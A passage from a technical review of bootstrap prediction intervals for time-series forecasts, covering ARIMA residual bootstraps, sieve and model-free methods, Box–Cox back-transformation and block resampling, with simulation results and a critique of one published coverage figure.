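y^*_{n+1} &= (1+\hat\phi^*_1)\,y_n - \hat\phi^*_1 y_{n-1} + a^*_{n+1} + \hat\theta^*_1 \hat a_n,\\
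y^*_{n+2} &= (1+\hat\phi^*_1)\,y^*_{n+1} - \hat\phi^*_1 y_n + a^*_{n+2} + \hat\theta^*_1 a^*_{n+1}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose an ARIMA(1,1,1) series has last two values 10 and 12, a last residual of 1, and coefficients $\phi_1 = 0.5$ and $\theta_1 = 0.4$. With no new shocks, the next two values are 13.4 and 14.1. A shock of 1 at the first step raises them by 1 and 1.9, to 14.4 and 16.0, and its effect eventually settles at 2.8. Because the effects of shocks accumulate, prediction intervals for integrated series keep widening.

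Seasonal models work the same way but use data from further back. The "airline model", a common choice for monthly data, takes the change from the same month a year earlier and then the month-to-month change in those changes. Forecasting from it requires the last 13 observations and the last 13 residuals.

### Experiments on an MA(2) model

Pascual and colleagues tested their method on the model $y_t = a_t - 0.3a_{t-1} + 0.7a_{t-2}$. They again used 1,000 series for each sample size (25, 50 and 100) and 1,000 true future values for each series. The table shows their results for nominal 80% intervals when the innovations follow a centred exponential distribution.

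| Steps ahead | Observations | Plug-in coverage | Plug-in misses below / above | Bootstrap coverage | Bootstrap misses below / above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 82.8% | 5.8% / 11.5% | 76.2% | 12.7% / 11.1% |
| 1 | 50 | 86.2% | 3.1% / 10.7% | 76.6% | 12.8% / 10.6% |
| 1 | 100 | 88.6% | 0.9% / 10.5% | 78.1% | 11.5% / 10.4% |
| 3 | 25 | 83.4% | 5.8% / 10.8% | 78.6% | 10.4% / 11.1% |
| 3 | 50 | 84.5% | 5.0% / 10.5% | 79.4% | 10.1% / 10.6% |
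| 3 | 100 | 85.2% | 4.3% / 10.5% | 79.6% | 10.0% / 10.3% |

The plug-in interval's coverage is closest to the nominal 80% with 25 observations, but only because two errors offset each other. With the true parameters, the interval would cover nearly 90% of future values and miss only those above its upper limit. In a short series, estimation error misplaces the limits, so some values also fall below the lower limit, which brings coverage closer to 80%. As the series gets longer, these lower misses disappear and coverage moves away from 80%.

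The bootstrap interval undercovers, mostly because too many values fall below it. The exponential distribution is densest at its lower end, so coverage is very sensitive to error in the lower limit. Setting the limit 0.2 too high raises the share of values below it from 10% to 26%, while setting it 0.2 too low can only reduce that share to zero. Errors in the two directions therefore don't cancel, which lowers average coverage.

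The bootstrap improves more clearly with the mixture innovations described earlier, of which one in ten is very large. Its nominal 95% interval for one step ahead covers 89.6%, 91.7% and 93.6% of future values with 25, 50 and 100 observations, while the plug-in interval covers about 90% at every length. With 25 observations the bootstrap does no better than the plug-in interval, partly because about 7% of series that short contain no large innovation, so resampling their residuals cannot produce one. With 100 observations the bootstrap's misses are also nearly balanced, with 3.0% of future values falling below the interval and 3.4% above it.

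### How much refitting adds

The 2001 article includes the fixed-parameter bootstrap, which separates the effect of non-normal innovations from that of estimation error. For an ARMA(1,1) model (one autoregressive and one moving-average term) with coefficients 0.7 and −0.3, Pascual and colleagues report these one-step coverages at a nominal 95%:

| Innovations | Observations | Plug-in | Fixed-parameter bootstrap | Refitting bootstrap |
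|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 25 | 92.7% | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| Normal | 100 | 94.5% | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| Exponential | 25 | 93.0% | 89.5% | 93.3% |
| Exponential | 100 | 94.4% | 93.1% | 94.9% |

Refitting adds two to four percentage points to coverage at 25 observations and less than two at 100. When the innovations are normal, the refitting bootstrap is no better than the plug-in interval, which has the advantage of assuming the correct distribution. When they are exponential, the two have similar coverage, but almost all the values that the plug-in interval misses lie above it. Gonçalves Mazzeu, Ruiz and Veiga, in *Model uncertainty and the forecast accuracy of ARMA models*, similarly conclude that at moderate sample sizes the error distribution is a more important source of uncertainty than parameter estimation or the choice of lags.

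For a long series with nearly normal residuals, the choice between plug-in and bootstrap intervals hardly matters. When Pascual and colleagues fitted an airline model to 165 months of Italian industrial production and forecast the next 24 months, the two kinds of interval nearly coincided.

### Experiments on an integrated model, and an anomaly

The 2004 experiments also include a series whose second differences follow an AR(1) model with coefficient 0.5, so $y_t = 2.5y_{t-1} - 2y_{t-2} + 0.5y_{t-3} + a_t$. For one-step-ahead forecasts with normal innovations and nominal coverage of 95%, the plug-in interval covers 93.3%, 94.2% and 94.6% at the three sample sizes, and the refitting bootstrap covers 91.6%, 93.1% and 94.0%. The plug-in interval is slightly better, as expected when its normality assumption holds.

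Pascual and colleagues report that the plug-in interval three steps ahead covers 97.9%, 98.8% and 99.2%, and conclude that standard intervals "deteriorate very seriously" even for normal innovations. These figures are almost certainly wrong. The model's moving-average weights are 1, 2.5 and 4.25, so the three-step error has variance $1 + 6.25 + 18.06 = 25.3$, and the 95% interval with the true parameters has length 19.7. The reported plug-in intervals have average lengths of 27.1, 27.5 and 27.7, moving further from 19.7 as the series gets longer. Estimation error cannot explain this, because the estimates converge to the true values. The bootstrap intervals use the same estimates, and their average lengths are 18.8, 19.3 and 19.5.

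The most likely explanation is a mistake in computing the three-step plug-in interval. The same inflation of about 40% appears with exponential innovations, both in this paper and in the 2001 article. The one-step results are unaffected. The three-step plug-in figures for this model should not count as evidence against the plug-in method, but the bootstrap figures, which show coverage of 91.3%, 93.2% and 94.1%, look sound.

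Other evidence suggests that plug-in intervals for integrated models are usually too narrow. Snyder and colleagues simulated quarterly series with normal errors from a model with a changing level, trend and seasonal pattern, which is equivalent to a seasonal ARIMA model with moving-average terms. Averaged over horizons of one to eight quarters, the plug-in interval achieved 68% of its nominal coverage with 16 observations, 83% with 36 and 92% with 72. For a simulation method that also varied the parameters, the figures were 89%, 91% and 95%.

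### The sieve bootstrap

The expansion that defeats the backward scheme also suggests a way to avoid moving-average terms altogether. If the weights on past observations die out, a long enough autoregression can approximate the model, and every quantity it needs is in the data. The sieve bootstrap does this, letting the order $p$ increase with the length of the series. As Alonso, Peña and Romo (2003), in *On sieve bootstrap prediction intervals*, describe it, the forecaster takes these steps:

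1. Choose the $p$ that minimises the AICC criterion, $n \log \hat\sigma_p^2 + 2(p+1)n/(n-p-2)$, where $\hat\sigma_p^2$ is the estimated innovation variance of the AR($p$) fit. The second term penalises extra coefficients.
2. Estimate the AR($p$) model by the Yule–Walker method, which matches the model's autocorrelations to those of the data.
3. Apply the refitting bootstrap to this AR($p$) model.

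The method is consistent for any invertible series that is a weighted sum of past independent innovations, provided the weights fade fast enough. This includes every stationary, invertible ARMA model and some processes with no ARMA form. The proof requires $p$ to grow more slowly than $(n/\log n)^{1/4}$, an asymptotic condition that does not help in choosing $p$ for 100 observations. Alonso and colleagues prove the full result only for the version that keeps the coefficients fixed, although they show that the re-estimated coefficients converge to the original estimates.

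In simulations with normal innovations and 100 series per case, Alonso found that the approximation had little effect on coverage. The nominal 95% sieve interval for one-step-ahead forecasts from the MA(2) model above covered 89.5%, 92.1% and 93.3% of future values with 25, 50 and 100 observations. For an AR(2) model, where an autoregression is exactly right, it covered 89.0%, 92.6% and 93.8%. For a process with no ARMA form, it covered 89.5%, 92.4% and 93.8%. The standard errors were 0.3 to 0.9 points, so the differences between the three processes are mostly noise. Most of the undercoverage seems to come from the short series.

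The sieve is preferable when the series is reasonably long and there is no good reason to assume a particular ARMA form. It is also faster, because Yule–Walker estimation only solves linear equations, while a model with moving-average terms usually needs a numerical search in every replicate. However, the sieve still treats the chosen $p$ as correct.

The sieve bootstrap is a poor choice when the autoregressive weights decay slowly. In the airline model that Pascual and colleagues simulated, the seasonal moving-average coefficient is −0.82, so the weights at lags of 12, 24 and 36 months shrink by only 18% a year. After ten years they are still at 14% of their initial size, and an autoregression would need more than 120 lags to approximate this two-coefficient model. The sieve also requires a stationary series, so the forecaster has to difference an integrated series first. Differencing once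 too often creates a moving-average coefficient of −1, which makes the series non-invertible, so the consistency result no longer applies.

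## Resampling on a log or Box–Cox scale

The models above give the innovations a single variance for the whole series. Many series fluctuate in proportion to their level, so a firm whose sales have grown tenfold also has much larger swings from month to month. The usual remedy is to model the logarithm or a power of the series and convert the forecasts back to the original units. Converting back preserves percentiles but not means, which determines how the interval should be built.

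### Why forecasters transform a series

Suppose the shocks to a series are typically 20% of its level. The series used to average 50, but it has grown, and its next value has a median of 100. A model fitted to the raw series estimates one standard deviation for all the shocks. If that estimate is 10, the typical shock when the level was 50, the plug-in 95% interval for the next value is 80.4 to 119.6. If the logarithm of the next value is normal with standard deviation 0.2, the interval has only a 68% chance of containing that value. Resampling the residuals would not help, because most of them come from the period when the series was lower and its shocks were smaller.

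On a log scale, a 20% shock has the same size at every level of the series, so residuals from any period can stand in for future innovations. Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (2005), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for power-transformed time series*, mention other reasons for transforming a series. A transformation can reduce the influence of outliers and bring the data closer to a normal distribution, and changes in a logarithm are easy to interpret as growth rates.

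The Box–Cox transformation, which the statisticians George Box and David Cox proposed in 1964, covers a whole family of powers. For a positive series $x_t$ and a power $\lambda$, it is

$$y_t = g(x_t) = \begin{cases} (x_t^\lambda - 1)/\lambda, & \lambda \neq 0,\\ \ln x_t, & \lambda = 0, \end{cases}$$

and its inverse is

$$x_t = g^{-1}(y_t) = \begin{cases} (1 + \lambda y_t)^{1/\lambda}, & \lambda \neq 0,\\ \exp(y_t), & \lambda = 0. \end{cases}$$

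The Box–Cox transformation $g$ only shifts the series by a constant when $\lambda = 1$, amounts to a square root when $\lambda = 1/2$, and approaches the logarithm as $\lambda$ approaches zero. A small change in $x$ changes $g(x)$ by about $x^{\lambda-1}$ times as much, so the transformation evens out shocks whose standard deviation is proportional to $x^{1-\lambda}$. The logarithm therefore suits shocks that grow in proportion to the level, and the square root suits shocks that grow with the square root of the level.

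### The 2005 procedure

Pascual and colleagues fit an ARIMA model to the transformed series and run the refitting bootstrap on that scale. They then convert each simulated future value to the original scale, $x^*_{n+h} = g^{-1}(y^*_{n+h})$, and take percentiles of the converted values. The same conversion can follow the fixed-parameter bootstrap. Because $g^{-1}$ is continuous, the consistency theorem for ARIMA models carries over to the original scale. If the simulated $y^*_{n+h}$ converges to the right distribution, so does $x^*_{n+h}$.

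Converting simulated values back to the original scale needs care when the series is close to zero and the Box–Cox power is not zero. Suppose the square root of the next value has a median of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are normal, about 2% of the simulated square roots will be negative. Squaring turns them into small positive numbers, which puts them in the wrong order. Setting them to zero before squaring avoids this. The logarithm does not have this problem because its inverse accepts any number.

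### What happens to percentiles and means

The Box–Cox transformation always increases with $x$, so it preserves order. For any number $q$ on the transformed scale,

$$P\big(x_{n+h} \le g^{-1}(q)\big) = P\big(y_{n+h} \le q\big).$$

If 2.5% of future logarithms fall below some limit, then 2.5% of future values fall below the exponential of that limit. The replicate with rank 25 on the log scale also keeps that rank after back-transformation, so the interval is the same whether percentiles are taken before or after back-transforming.

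The back-transformed interval has the same coverage as the interval on the transformed scale. The 2005 simulations include the ARMA(1,1) model from the previous section but treat its output as the logarithm of the series. With 100 observations and exponential innovations, the fixed-parameter bootstrap covers 93.2% of values on the original scale and the refitting bootstrap covers 94.9%. The earlier experiment without a transformation gave 93.1% and 94.9%.

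Back-transforming the mean of the replicates does not give their mean on the original scale. Suppose three replicates have logarithms 4.4, 4.6 and 4.9, so that their values are 81.5, 99.5 and 134.3. Their median is 99.5, the exponential of the middle logarithm, but their mean is 105.1, while the exponential of the mean logarithm is 102.9. The mean is higher because exponentiation stretches large values more than small ones. If the forecast error on the log scale is normal with standard deviation $\sigma_h$, the mean of the future value is $\exp(\sigma_h^2/2)$ times its median.

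A forecaster who exponentiates a log-scale forecast is forecasting the median, not the mean. The median minimises expected absolute error, and the mean minimises expected squared error. Converting the median to the mean requires a distributional assumption, and this correction can make the forecast less accurate. In *Does the Box-Cox transformation help in forecasting macroeconomic time series?* (2011), Proietti and Lütkepohl tested forecasts of 530 monthly series of industrial production and retail turnover. At short horizons, the plain back-transformed forecast typically had a lower squared error than the corrected one, even though the correction is meant to minimise squared error. Nelson and Granger had reached the same conclusion with 21 series in *Box-Cox transform and economic series* (1979). The likely reason is that the transformed series were not normally distributed.

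The forecaster can estimate the mean without assuming normality by converting each bootstrap replicate back to the original scale and averaging the resulting $x^*_{n+h}$. Totals also require conversion first. For an interval around a year's sales, the forecaster has to exponentiate the 12 monthly logarithms in each simulated path and then sum the results, because the exponential of a sum of logarithms is the product of the monthly sales.

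### Three intervals without the bootstrap

Pascual and colleagues compare the bootstrap with three formula-based intervals. Here $\hat y$ is the forecast on the log scale and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of its error.

- The symmetric interval treats the future value on the original scale as normal. It adds and subtracts $z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{V}$ around the estimated mean $\exp(\hat y + \sigma_h^2/2)$, where $V = \exp(2\hat y + \sigma_h^2)\,(\exp(\sigma_h^2) - 1)$.
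- The back-transformed interval computes the plug-in limits on the log scale and exponentiates them, giving $\exp(\hat y \pm z_{\alpha/2}\sigma_h)$.
- The bias-multiplied interval, which Victor Guerrero proposed in 1993, multiplies both of these back-transformed limits by $\exp(\sigma_h^2/2)$, the factor that turns the median into the mean.

For other powers, Guerrero's factor is

$$\left\{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\left[1 + 2(\lambda^{-1}-1)\,\sigma_h^2/\hat y^2\right]^{1/2}\right\}^{1/\lambda},$$

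where $\hat y$ now stands for the forecast of $x^\lambda$ and $\sigma_h$ for the standard deviation of its error.

If a forecaster knows that a future value has a median of 100 and that its logarithm is normal with standard deviation 0.2, the back-transformed 95% limits are $100\exp(\pm 1.96 \times 0.2)$, or 67.6 and 148.0. On the original scale, the mean is 102.0, which is the median times the bias factor of 1.020, and the standard deviation is 20.6.

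| Interval | Limits | Misses below | Misses above | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 61.6 to 142.4 | 0.8% | 3.9% | 95.4% |
| Back-transformed | 67.6 to 148.0 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 95.0% |
| Bias-multiplied | 68.9 to 151.0 | 3.1% | 2.0% | 94.9% |

Too few outcomes fall below the symmetric interval and too many fall above it, and its coverage is nearly right only because these errors offset each other. The imbalance grows with the uncertainty. When $\sigma_h$ exceeds about 0.48, the lower 95% limit is negative, and because the series can only take positive values, every miss is above the interval.

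The bias factor corrects the point forecast, but the limits are percentiles and need no correction. Multiplying the limits by the factor shifts both up by $\sigma_h/2$ standard deviations on the log scale. In the example the shift is 0.1 standard deviations, which moves the limits from −1.96 and 1.96 to −1.86 and 2.06. With $\sigma_h = 0.5$, 4.4% of outcomes would fall below the interval and 1.4% above it. The multiplied interval is longer than the back-transformed one and covers slightly less.

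The working-paper version, Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (2001), *Bootstrap Prediction Intervals for Power-transformed Time Series*, states that the innovation variance affects the length of the intervals but not their coverage. This holds for the back-transformed and bootstrap intervals, but the coverage of the symmetric and bias-multiplied intervals depends on $\sigma_h$.

### The 2005 simulations

In the published study, Pascual and colleagues simulated series whose logarithms follow an ARIMA model. They used 50 and 100 observations, horizons of one and three steps, and three innovation distributions: normal, $t$ with 5 degrees of freedom, and a centred exponential reversed so that its long tail is on the left. They simulated as many series and future values as in their earlier experiments. The table shows one-step-ahead coverage for 50 observations, and the brackets give the misses below and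 above the interval.

| Interval | AR(1), normal, nominal 95% | AR(1), $t$, nominal 80% | ARMA(1,1), exponential, nominal 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 95.0% (0.3 / 4.7) | 84.8% (6.0 / 9.2) | 99.7% (0.1 / 0.3) |
| Back-transformed | 94.2% (2.9 / 2.9) | 82.4% (8.8 / 8.8) | 94.1% (5.8 / 0.1) |
| Bias-multiplied | 93.9% (4.0 / 2.1) | 81.9% (11.2 / 7.0) | 92.0% (8.0 / 0.0) |
| Fixed-parameter bootstrap | 92.4% (3.8 / 3.8) | 78.1% (10.9 / 11.0) | 90.9% (3.8 / 5.3) |
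| Refitting bootstrap | 93.5% (3.3 / 3.2) | 79.2% (10.4 / 10.5) | 94.3% (3.4 / 2.3) |

With normal innovations, the back-transformed interval is slightly better than either bootstrap, as the plug-in interval also was on the original scale. With 100 observations, it covers 94.6% and the refitting bootstrap covers 94.1%. At both sample sizes, the symmetric interval misses more often on one side than the other. Three steps ahead, where $\sigma_h$ is 0.52, its lower limit is usually negative, and nearly all the values it misses are above its upper limit.

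The $t$ distribution produces more large shocks than the normal, and also more small ones. The back-transformed interval therefore covers too much at the 80% level. Its coverage rises from 82.4% with 50 observations to 83.1% with 100, and it would be 84% if the forecaster knew the parameters. The refitting bootstrap covers 79.2% and 79.5% at the same two sample sizes.

In the exponential case, the back-transformed interval and the refitting bootstrap cover almost the same share of future values, but their average lengths are 4.02 and 2.28, compared with 1.99 for an interval built from the true distribution. The innovations have a variance of 0.5 and cannot exceed 0.71 on the log scale, so the next value can be at most about twice what it would be without a shock. The normal formula puts the upper limit at about four times that value. The range between these two limits contains only values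 that cannot occur, while more than 5% of future values fall below the lower limit. The symmetric interval is even longer, at 4.43. With known parameters it would contain every possible value, which explains its 99.7% coverage.

Refitting also matters most in the exponential case. The distribution is now densest at the top, so errors in the upper limit reduce coverage the most. Refitting varies the coefficients, which pushes that limit outwards and reduces misses above the interval from 5.3% to 2.3%. With 100 observations, refitting still adds 1.7 percentage points to coverage. But Pascual and colleagues acknowledge that an exponential distribution may look unrealistic for real data. In their integrated model, whose log changes follow an AR(1) with coefficient 0.3 and $t$ innovations, refitting adds less than one point.

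Their real examples are too short to be conclusive. In one, they fitted the model to 65 months of sales of an engineering product, with $\lambda = 1/3$, and forecast the next 12. They report that the bootstrap intervals are always shorter than the back-transformed ones, with the same coverage, but their results contain exceptions. For example, the 95% interval one step ahead has a length of 174.7 with the bootstrap and 166.2 without it. With 12 future values, a single miss changes the measured coverage by 8 points, so equal measured coverage is weak evidence that the true coverage is equal.

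### When the power is estimated

These simulations treat the power as known. In practice, the forecaster usually chooses it from the same data, either by maximum likelihood or by finding the power that gives the most accurate one-step forecasts. Proietti and Lütkepohl used the second approach, after rescaling the transformed series so that the errors for different powers were comparable.

The estimated Box–Cox power can be very uncertain. For French clothing production, with 21 years of monthly data, the estimate was 0.28 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.61, which ranges from practically a logarithm to beyond a square root. The data ruled out a power of 1 (no transformation) for 99 of the 530 series studied, and for 94 of those 99 the estimate was compatible with a logarithm.

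The effect of a wrong power depends on where the series ends. Suppose the logarithm is right and the shocks have a log-scale standard deviation of 0.2, as in the example, but the forecaster uses a square root. If the series ends near its usual level of 100, the 95% limits are about 64.6 and 143.0. Coverage is still 94.9%, although 1.5% of outcomes fall below the interval and 3.7% above it. If the forecaster instead estimated the shocks when the series was around 50 and it has since risen to 100, the limits are 74.2 and 129.6 and coverage is only 83.5%, compared with 68% without any transformation. The median forecast is 100 in every case. More generally, a transformation may barely change the forecasts and still have a large effect on the prediction intervals, as Hyndman and Athanasopoulos note in the chapter *Transformations and adjustments* of an online version of their textbook.

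Yeo (2011), in *Asymptotics in Transformed ARMA Models*, estimates the power and the ARMA coefficients together by maximum likelihood and converts the plug-in limits back with the estimated power. Yeo proves that the coverage of this interval converges to the nominal level as the series grows. The estimated power converges to the true one, so the standardised forecast error on the transformed scale becomes normal, and the order-preserving argument above carries the result over to the original scale.

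The theorem assumes that the transformed series is exactly normal, but as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) points out, the logarithm is the only Box–Cox transformation that can make it so. A positive power of a positive number cannot be negative, whereas a normal variable can take any value. The problem is negligible when the series stays far from zero and more serious otherwise. The likelihood used to estimate the power relies on the same assumption.

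Evidence for short series is thin. Yeo cites 2007 simulations by Cho, Oh and Yeo in which transformed intervals came closer to the nominal coverage than untransformed ones. Transforming can therefore help, but the simulations do not isolate the coverage lost by estimating the power. *Selection of the optimal Box-Cox transformation parameter* (2015) forecasts fertility rates by age, using the power that gave the best forecasts in successive tests within the sample. The chosen power, 0.46, gave better interval scores than the logarithm at every horizon on later data. An interval score combines an interval's length with a penalty for misses, so a better score does not necessarily mean better coverage.

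The bootstrap could in principle include the uncertainty in the power by re-estimating it on each artificial series, as it does the coefficients. Pascual and colleagues left this for future research because it is not obvious which inverse transformation to use afterwards. A natural choice would be to transform the real series with each replicate's power, simulate from the last transformed values and convert back with the same power, to keep each replicate on one scale. The artificial series would also have to be converted back to the original units before the power is re-estimated. Until someone has tested such a scheme in short series, the logarithm is the safer choice whenever the data are compatible with it, because the simulations above apply most directly to it.

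### Transforming the dependence away

A Box–Cox transformation changes the scale of each value but leaves the dependence between values for a model to handle. Dimitris Politis proposed a more ambitious kind of transformation, which turns the whole series into nearly independent values that the bootstrap can resample directly. He set out the principle in *Model-free Model-fitting and Predictive Distributions* and called it model-free, because it does not need an equation such as an AR($p$) model. Wang and Politis (2019), in *Model-free Bootstrap for a General Class of Stationary Time Series*, apply it to forecasts one step ahead:

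1. Replace each observation by the share of the series that lies at or below it, which gives a number between 0 and 1.
2. Convert these shares to normal scores. An observation at the 84th percentile becomes 1, and one at the median becomes 0.
3. Estimate the correlations between the scores at different lags and use them to remove from each score the part that earlier scores predict. After rescaling, the results are close to independent.
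4. Draw one of these values at random, and reverse the steps, starting from the real series, to obtain a simulated next observation.

Suppose the scores follow an AR(1) model with coefficient 0.5 and the last observation is at the 84th percentile, so its score is 1. The next score is $0.5 \times 1 + \sqrt{0.75}\,\xi$, where $\xi$ is the value drawn. If $\xi = -1$, the next score is −0.37, so the simulated observation is the 36th percentile of the series' own distribution. The first two steps serve the same purpose as a Box–Cox transformation, but they estimate the transformation's shape from the data instead of choosing it from a family of powers.

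Wang and Politis include estimation error by generating artificial series and re-estimating every step on each one. They then take percentiles of the predictive root, which is the simulated future value minus its point forecast, and add them to the forecast from the real data.

The method still restricts the dependence by assuming that the series is an increasing or decreasing function of a stationary normal series. This rules out GARCH models, whose values are uncorrelated but whose variance depends on the past, because uncorrelated normal scores would be independent. Also, if step 1 uses the raw shares, every simulated value has already occurred, so the interval cannot extend beyond the observed range. A smoothed estimate of the distribution removes this restriction but takes longer to compute.

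Wang and Politis tested four variants of the model-free method on three models, using series of 100 observations. Their nominal 95% intervals covered between 89.2% and 95.0% of future values, compared with 91.4% to 94.4% for the sieve bootstrap. Each figure comes from 1,000 series with one future value each, so its standard error is 0.7 to 1 percentage point, and the intervals used only 250 replicates. On this evidence, the model-free method performs about as well as the sieve bootstrap in series of this length. *Predictive inference for locally stationary time series* (2017) extends the method to series whose distribution changes slowly and applies it to climate data.

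## Resampling blocks, and how it compares with resampling residuals

Block resampling copies runs of consecutive values instead of using a model to remove the dependence between them. Forecasters apply it to the raw series, to the residuals of a deliberately simple model, or to the remainder after transforming the series and removing its trend and seasonality. They build the interval differently in each case, and the most popular procedure, bagging, needs an extra step to produce a prediction interval.

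### The moving block bootstrap

A series of $n$ observations contains $n-l+1$ overlapping blocks of length $l$. The moving block bootstrap, which Hans Künsch proposed in 1989, draws blocks at random with replacement, joins them end to end until the new series has at least $n$ observations, and drops any beyond the $n$th.

The series 1, −1, 0, 0, 2, 2 has five overlapping blocks of length 2: (1, −1), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). Drawing the fourth, the first and the fifth gives the artificial series 0, 2, 1, −1, 2, 2. Every step in this series also occurs in the original, except the two at the joins, from 2 to 1 and from −1 to 2.

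*Forecasting: theory and practice* (2020), a review by Petropoulos and co-authors, lists the main variants of the block bootstrap. The non-overlapping version cuts the series once into separate blocks and resamples them. The moving version uses overlapping blocks, so observations near the ends of the series appear in fewer of them. With 50 observations and blocks of 8, an observation in the middle belongs to eight of the 43 blocks, but the last observation belongs to only one. The circular version corrects this imbalance by joining the end of the series to its beginning before drawing blocks. The stationary bootstrap gives the blocks random lengths, so that joins are equally likely at every position.

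### Choosing the block length

Short blocks break the dependence in many places. Long blocks preserve more of it, but the replicates then consist of a few large pieces of the same series and resemble one another too closely. The usual compromise lets the block length grow with the cube root of $n$. Wang and Politis use a rule of this kind, which Politis and White proposed in 2004 and Patton later helped to correct. It estimates the multiplier from the correlations in the data. For an AR(1) series with coefficient $\phi_1$, the rule amounts to

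$$l = \left[\frac{3}{2}\left(\frac{2\phi_1}{1-\phi_1^2}\right)^2 n\right]^{1/3}.$$

With a coefficient of 0.6, this gives block lengths of about 6 for 50 observations and 8 for 100. With a coefficient of 0.9 and 200 observations, the block length is 30, so each replicate consists of about seven blocks.

The rule minimises the error in estimating the variance of the series' mean, so it is only a starting point for prediction intervals, which must cover future values. Even for the mean, intervals from resampling blocks can undercover. Gilda (2026), in *tsbootstrap*, computed 90% confidence intervals for the mean of simulated series, with 5,000 series in each case. For an AR(1) with coefficient 0.9 and 200 observations, intervals from resampling single observations covered the true mean 28% of the time, those from resampling blocks about 70%, and those from the sieve bootstrap, which fits a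 long autoregression, 83%. Most of the blocks' shortfall comes from the joins between them. Values on opposite sides of a join are independent, so resampling such a series in blocks of 30 removes about 30% of the variance of its mean.

Both methods undercover badly when the dependence dies out very slowly. In Gilda's series of 1,000 observations with long memory, where the correlations fade more slowly than in any stationary AR model, coverage was 27% to 29% for the block bootstrap intervals and 22% for the sieve bootstrap intervals.

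### What the joins cost a forecast

Resampling blocks weakens the autocorrelation that a forecasting model estimates. In an AR(1) series with coefficient 0.6, neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.6. With blocks of 8, one neighbouring pair in eight spans a join between blocks and has a correlation of about zero, so the average over the replicate is $0.6 \times 7/8$, or about 0.53. With block length $l$, the correlation at lag $k$ falls by the fraction $k/l$, so here it is zero from lag 8 onwards.

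Suppose a forecaster re-estimates the coefficient on such replicates and then simulates the future from the real last value, with residuals from the original fit. With a coefficient of 0.53, the standard deviation of the three-step forecast error is 1.16 instead of 1.22. The 95% interval is 4.56 wide instead of 4.78, or about 5% too narrow. It is also centered too low, because the three-step forecast from a last value of 2 drops from 0.43 to 0.29.

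If the residuals also come from the replicate, the intervals become too long instead of too short. A coefficient of 0.53 fits poorly where blocks join, so the replicate's residuals are larger than the real innovations. This makes the one-step interval about 6% too long and the three-step interval about 1% too long. Longer blocks reduce both problems. With blocks of 24, the average coefficient is 0.575, but a series of 50 observations has only 27 such blocks, and each replicate consists of just two or three of them.

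A forecaster can also avoid the joins between blocks. Wang and Politis resample blocks of overlapping groups of consecutive values and compute correlations only within a group. For an AR(1) model, this means resampling pairs of neighbours and regressing the second member of each pair on the first, so that no pair crosses a join. This removes the bias towards zero but not the other weaknesses of blocks. Wang and Politis tested the method on a series that is an increasing function of an AR(1) with coefficient 0.5. With 100 observations, their nominal 95% confidence intervals for the lag-one autocovariance covered the true value 82% of the time, against 88% for the sieve bootstrap. With 2,000 observations, the figures were 91.5% and 95.5%.

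### Blocks of the raw series

The most direct way to use blocks for forecasting is to draw a block at random and treat it as the future. This ignores where the series ended. In the AR(1) example with normal innovations of variance 1, values drawn at random from the series have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.25, so the 95% interval is −2.45 to 2.45 whatever the last observation was.

This interval covers 95% of future values when averaged over many series. Its conditional coverage is nearly 99% if the series ended at 0, but 89% if it ended at 2 and 74% if it ended at 3. It is also 25% longer than an interval that uses the last observation. Wang and Politis do not consider the block bootstrap viable for one-step prediction, although they use it as a benchmark for confidence intervals.

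Raw blocks can still be used to re-estimate a forecasting method if something else links the forecasts to the latest observations. *Time Series Forecast Intervals using Circular Bootstrapped Training Simulation* (2026) combines circular blocks with a nearest-neighbour forecaster, which finds past stretches similar to the latest one and forecasts from what followed them. Its intervals are valid in long series under weak dependence. In short series the joins between blocks matter here too, because some of the continuations the forecaster finds will cross a join and contain a sequence of values that never occurred.

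### Blocks of residuals from a short autoregression

Li (2021), in *Semiparametric Block Bootstrap Prediction Intervals for Parsimonious Autoregression*, applies blocks to residuals. The usual residual bootstrap needs a model with enough lags to leave uncorrelated residuals, and in a short series each extra coefficient adds estimation error. Li fits an AR(1) whatever the true model is, accepts that its residuals will be correlated, and uses blocks to carry that correlation into the simulated future. The procedure modifies the backward scheme of Thombs and Schucany, which gives every artificial series the same last value as the real one:

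1. Fit an AR(1) forwards and another backwards by least squares, and keep both sets of residuals.
2. Start from the last observation and generate an artificial past with the backward model, using blocks of backward residuals as shocks.
3. Re-estimate the forward coefficient on the artificial series.
4. Simulate the future from the real last observation with the new coefficient, using blocks of forward residuals as shocks.
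5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 and take percentiles of the simulated values.

Li simulated 20,000 series of 50 observations from an AR(2) model with coefficients 0.75 and −0.5, and computed 90% intervals using 1,000 replicates and blocks of length 4. The Thombs–Schucany intervals used an AR(2), the correct model. With normal innovations, the block intervals covered 88.3% of values five steps ahead, and the Thombs–Schucany intervals covered 85.4%. A third method, which fits a separate regression for each horizon, covered 82.9%. The ranking hardly changed with exponential or mixture innovations.

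In a second experiment the true model was an ARMA(1,1), which no finite autoregression matches exactly. The block intervals had better coverage than Thombs–Schucany intervals from an AR(2), AR(3) or AR(4), which got worse as the number of lags rose. Li then chose the number of lags with the Breusch–Godfrey test, which checks whether residuals are predictable from their own past. With strong dependence, the block intervals were better at all five horizons. With weak dependence (coefficients of 0.4 and 0.2), they were better one and two steps ahead and worse beyond that.

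Li explains this as a trade-off between preserving correlation and adding variation. Counting the possible futures shows how much variation blocks can remove. An AR(1) fitted to 50 observations has 49 residuals. Resampling them one at a time allows $49^3$, or 117,649, sequences of three shocks, while blocks of 4 allow only 46. When the residuals are nearly independent, blocks still reduce the variety this much but preserve almost no correlation.

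The advantage at one step needs a different explanation. A one-step forecast uses a single shock, the first value of a randomly chosen block, which is the same as a randomly drawn residual. Blocks therefore affect a one-step interval only through the re-estimated coefficient. The advantage probably comes mainly from estimating one coefficient instead of several, and a Thombs–Schucany interval from a too-short autoregression might have the same advantage.

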